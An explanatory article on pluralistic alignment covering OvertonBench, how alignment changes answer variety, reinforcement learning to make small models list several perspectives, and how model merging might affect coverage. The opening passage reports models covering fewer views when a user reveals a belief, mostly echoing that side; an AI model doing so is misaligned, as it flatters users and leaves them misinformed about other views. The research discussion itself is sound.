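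Models covered fewer opinions when the user revealed a belief. In the casino town, a model might give all three views to someone who asks a neutral question, but mostly arguments in favour to someone who mentions wanting the casino. A test with only neutral questions would not detect this difference. A poorly designed test of steering might even score the second answer as a success, although the user never asked for one side.

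Reddit's users are not representative of the public, and peer reviewers pointed out that they are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit, and noted that the method also works with other sources. The reviewers also asked for evidence that people find the higher-scoring responses more pluralistic. Such evidence is less necessary for OvertonBench because its scores come from people's own judgements of whether an answer represents them.

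### Variety between answers and variety within one answer

Alignment training tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that variety appears to fall mainly because training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and produces longer answers that each contain information from several of the base model's answers. Much of the variety that was spread across separate answers therefore appears within a single answer. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information.

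As the title suggests, a model can gain Overton pluralism while losing distributional pluralism. In the casino town, this would happen if a model stated one view per answer before alignment, and alignment taught it to state all three every time.

This explanation cannot account for the narrowing on multiple-choice surveys, where the model gives one option and cannot combine several. Even an answer that combines everything the base model tends to write can leave out views that people hold, as OvertonBench's low scores for aligned models suggest.

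Coverage is also difficult to measure. A 2024 version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* includes a prompt that has a language model label each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions too simple for a benchmark. For example, an answer that argues for and against the casino would count as "both" even if it never mentioned limits.

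Lake and colleagues also found that a base model can produce answers like those of an aligned model without fine-tuning, given some examples and hints about the content. The parent of a merge may therefore already be able to combine several views in one answer, and fine-tuning may mainly determine how often the model does so.

### Training a small model to list views

Developers can also train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to present several perspectives without being asked.

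Fu and colleagues took their data from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed duplicates and added perspectives where needed, so that every situation had at least five distinct ones. They fine-tuned each model on about 16,000 example answers, which list the perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples, with a three-part reward.

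- **Coverage** is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches. A sentence-similarity model pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one reference, so one vague sentence cannot match several. This part is worth up to 1.5 points.
- **Uniqueness** is the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists, and is worth up to 0.3 points.
- **Format** is worth up to 0.2 points for following the required layout.

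The reward does not include validity. The casino answer that adds compulsory gambling could therefore receive as high a reward as the one that lists only the three real views, because it would match all three references and its four perspectives would all be distinct. The uniqueness term discourages padding by repetition. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the answers kept getting longer and contained more repetition, while coverage hardly changed.

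The table compares untrained models, which were explicitly told to give several perspectives, with trained models, which were not. The score on ValuePrism situations estimates, from 0 to 100, how strongly an answer implies the reference perspectives. The other score uses OvertonBench's questions but a different automated judge and an adjusted procedure, so it is not comparable with the human scores above.

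| Model | ValuePrism, instructed | ValuePrism, trained | OvertonBench questions, instructed | OvertonBench questions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

All four trained models beat GPT-5.4 on ValuePrism situations, which resemble their training data, but none did on OvertonBench's questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training raised the score by 72 per cent on ValuePrism and by only 10 per cent on OvertonBench's questions. The models learned to list perspectives but were worse at finding the views that people hold on unfamiliar questions.

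Fu and colleagues also compared their models with a version of Modular Pluralism, which summarises comments from several community models. This version scored 39.2 on ValuePrism and 0.389 on OvertonBench's questions. The trained Qwen3 8B scored higher on both, so one fixed set of weights, suitably trained, can cover at least as much as a system of several models.

### What a merge might inherit

None of these studies compares a merged model's coverage with that of the models it was made from, so any conclusion about merging is an inference. There is no reason to expect an average of two one-sided models to list both sides. If group A's model produces only arguments for a casino and group B's only arguments against it, neither has learned to write "some residents think this, while others think that". The merged model is more likely to produce an argument for something in between.

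If one ingredient model tends to list the different views, the merge could still inherit that tendency. The table shows how this might work in three hypothetical cases, assuming that the merge behaves like a logarithmic pool of whole answers. An answer that sets out all three casino views counts as a fourth possible answer.

| Ingredient models | Answers that list all views, each ingredient (%) | Answers that list all views, even merge (%) |
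|---|---|---|
| Group A's and group B's, which never list views | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Group A's and group B's, which sometimes list views | 10 and 10 | 23 |
| Group A's and one trained to list views | 1 and 97 | 41 |

In the middle case, each group's model gives its own favourite 72 per cent of the time, the compromise 17 per cent and the other group's favourite 1 per cent. Answers that list views become more common in the merged model for the same reason that compromises do, and the average coverage of an answer rises from 0.40 to 0.48. So the compromise effect, which is bad for distributional pluralism, could help Overton pluralism if the models being merged already list views some of the time.

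In the last case, group A's model gives the three single views in 79, 19 and 1 per cent of its answers, and the other ingredient gives each single view 1 per cent of the time. The result depends heavily on how often group A's model produces a list. If it did so only once in 10,000 answers, lists would make up about 6 per cent of the merge's answers instead of 41. This could easily happen if group A's members disliked every response that included the other side's view, because preference training would then teach the model to avoid such responses.

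Real merges generate text word by word, so these percentages are only illustrations. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Kim, Jang and colleagues, who merged wordy and brief models. The merged model could use both styles reliably only when each ingredient model had been trained on both. By analogy, a developer who wants a merged model to list views should probably train every ingredient model to list them.

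But a developer who already has a model that lists views well may not need to merge it. The best reason to merge would be that the groups' models produce arguments the listing model leaves out. For example, a model trained on group B's answers might give more reasons to refuse a casino. The developer could instead train a model on those arguments. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests drawing a batch of answers and training a model to produce a synthesis of all of them. If the batch came from both groups' models, the trained model could learn each side's arguments without the developer averaging any weights.

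### A coverage test for merges

A direct test would independently vary which view a model is trained to support and whether it is trained to list the other views too. A researcher would train two models for each group from the same parent. The one-sided model would argue only for the group's view, while the listing model would set out every view and then recommend the group's own. The researcher would then make three kinds of even merge, using the same coefficients for every question.

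| Even merge | If merges inherit the habit | If averaging destroys the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both ingredients one-sided | Low coverage | Low coverage |
| One ingredient one-sided, one listing | Intermediate coverage | Low coverage |
| Both ingredients listing | About as high as the ingredients | Well below the ingredients |

A third possible result is that a merge of two one-sided models lists more views than either model does alone. Averaging might have created this habit, or it might have moved the merge back towards a parent model that already had it. The researcher should therefore also score the parent and each one-sided model merged with the parent. The result would suggest that combining the two groups produced the coverage only if the merge of their models beat all of these.

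The prompts should ask about the issue without requesting several views, because a model that gives several views on request might only be following instructions. Some prompts should reveal the user's own opinion, as in PluralEval. The questions should cover both politics and everyday values, and some should have a popular middle position, where a merged model is most likely to offer a compromise instead of a list of views.

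People from each opinion group would rate the answers, as in OvertonBench, and the researcher would also count the views in the answers that nobody supports. Longer answers have room for more views, so every model should have the same word limit.

The same experiment could measure distributional pluralism if the researcher drew many answers to each question and recorded which view each one recommended. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) similarly scores one set of generated reviews for both coverage and Jensen-Shannon divergence from human texts. A test of Overton pluralism has to score each answer separately, but this paper measures coverage across the whole set, so a model could score well even if each review expressed a single perspective.
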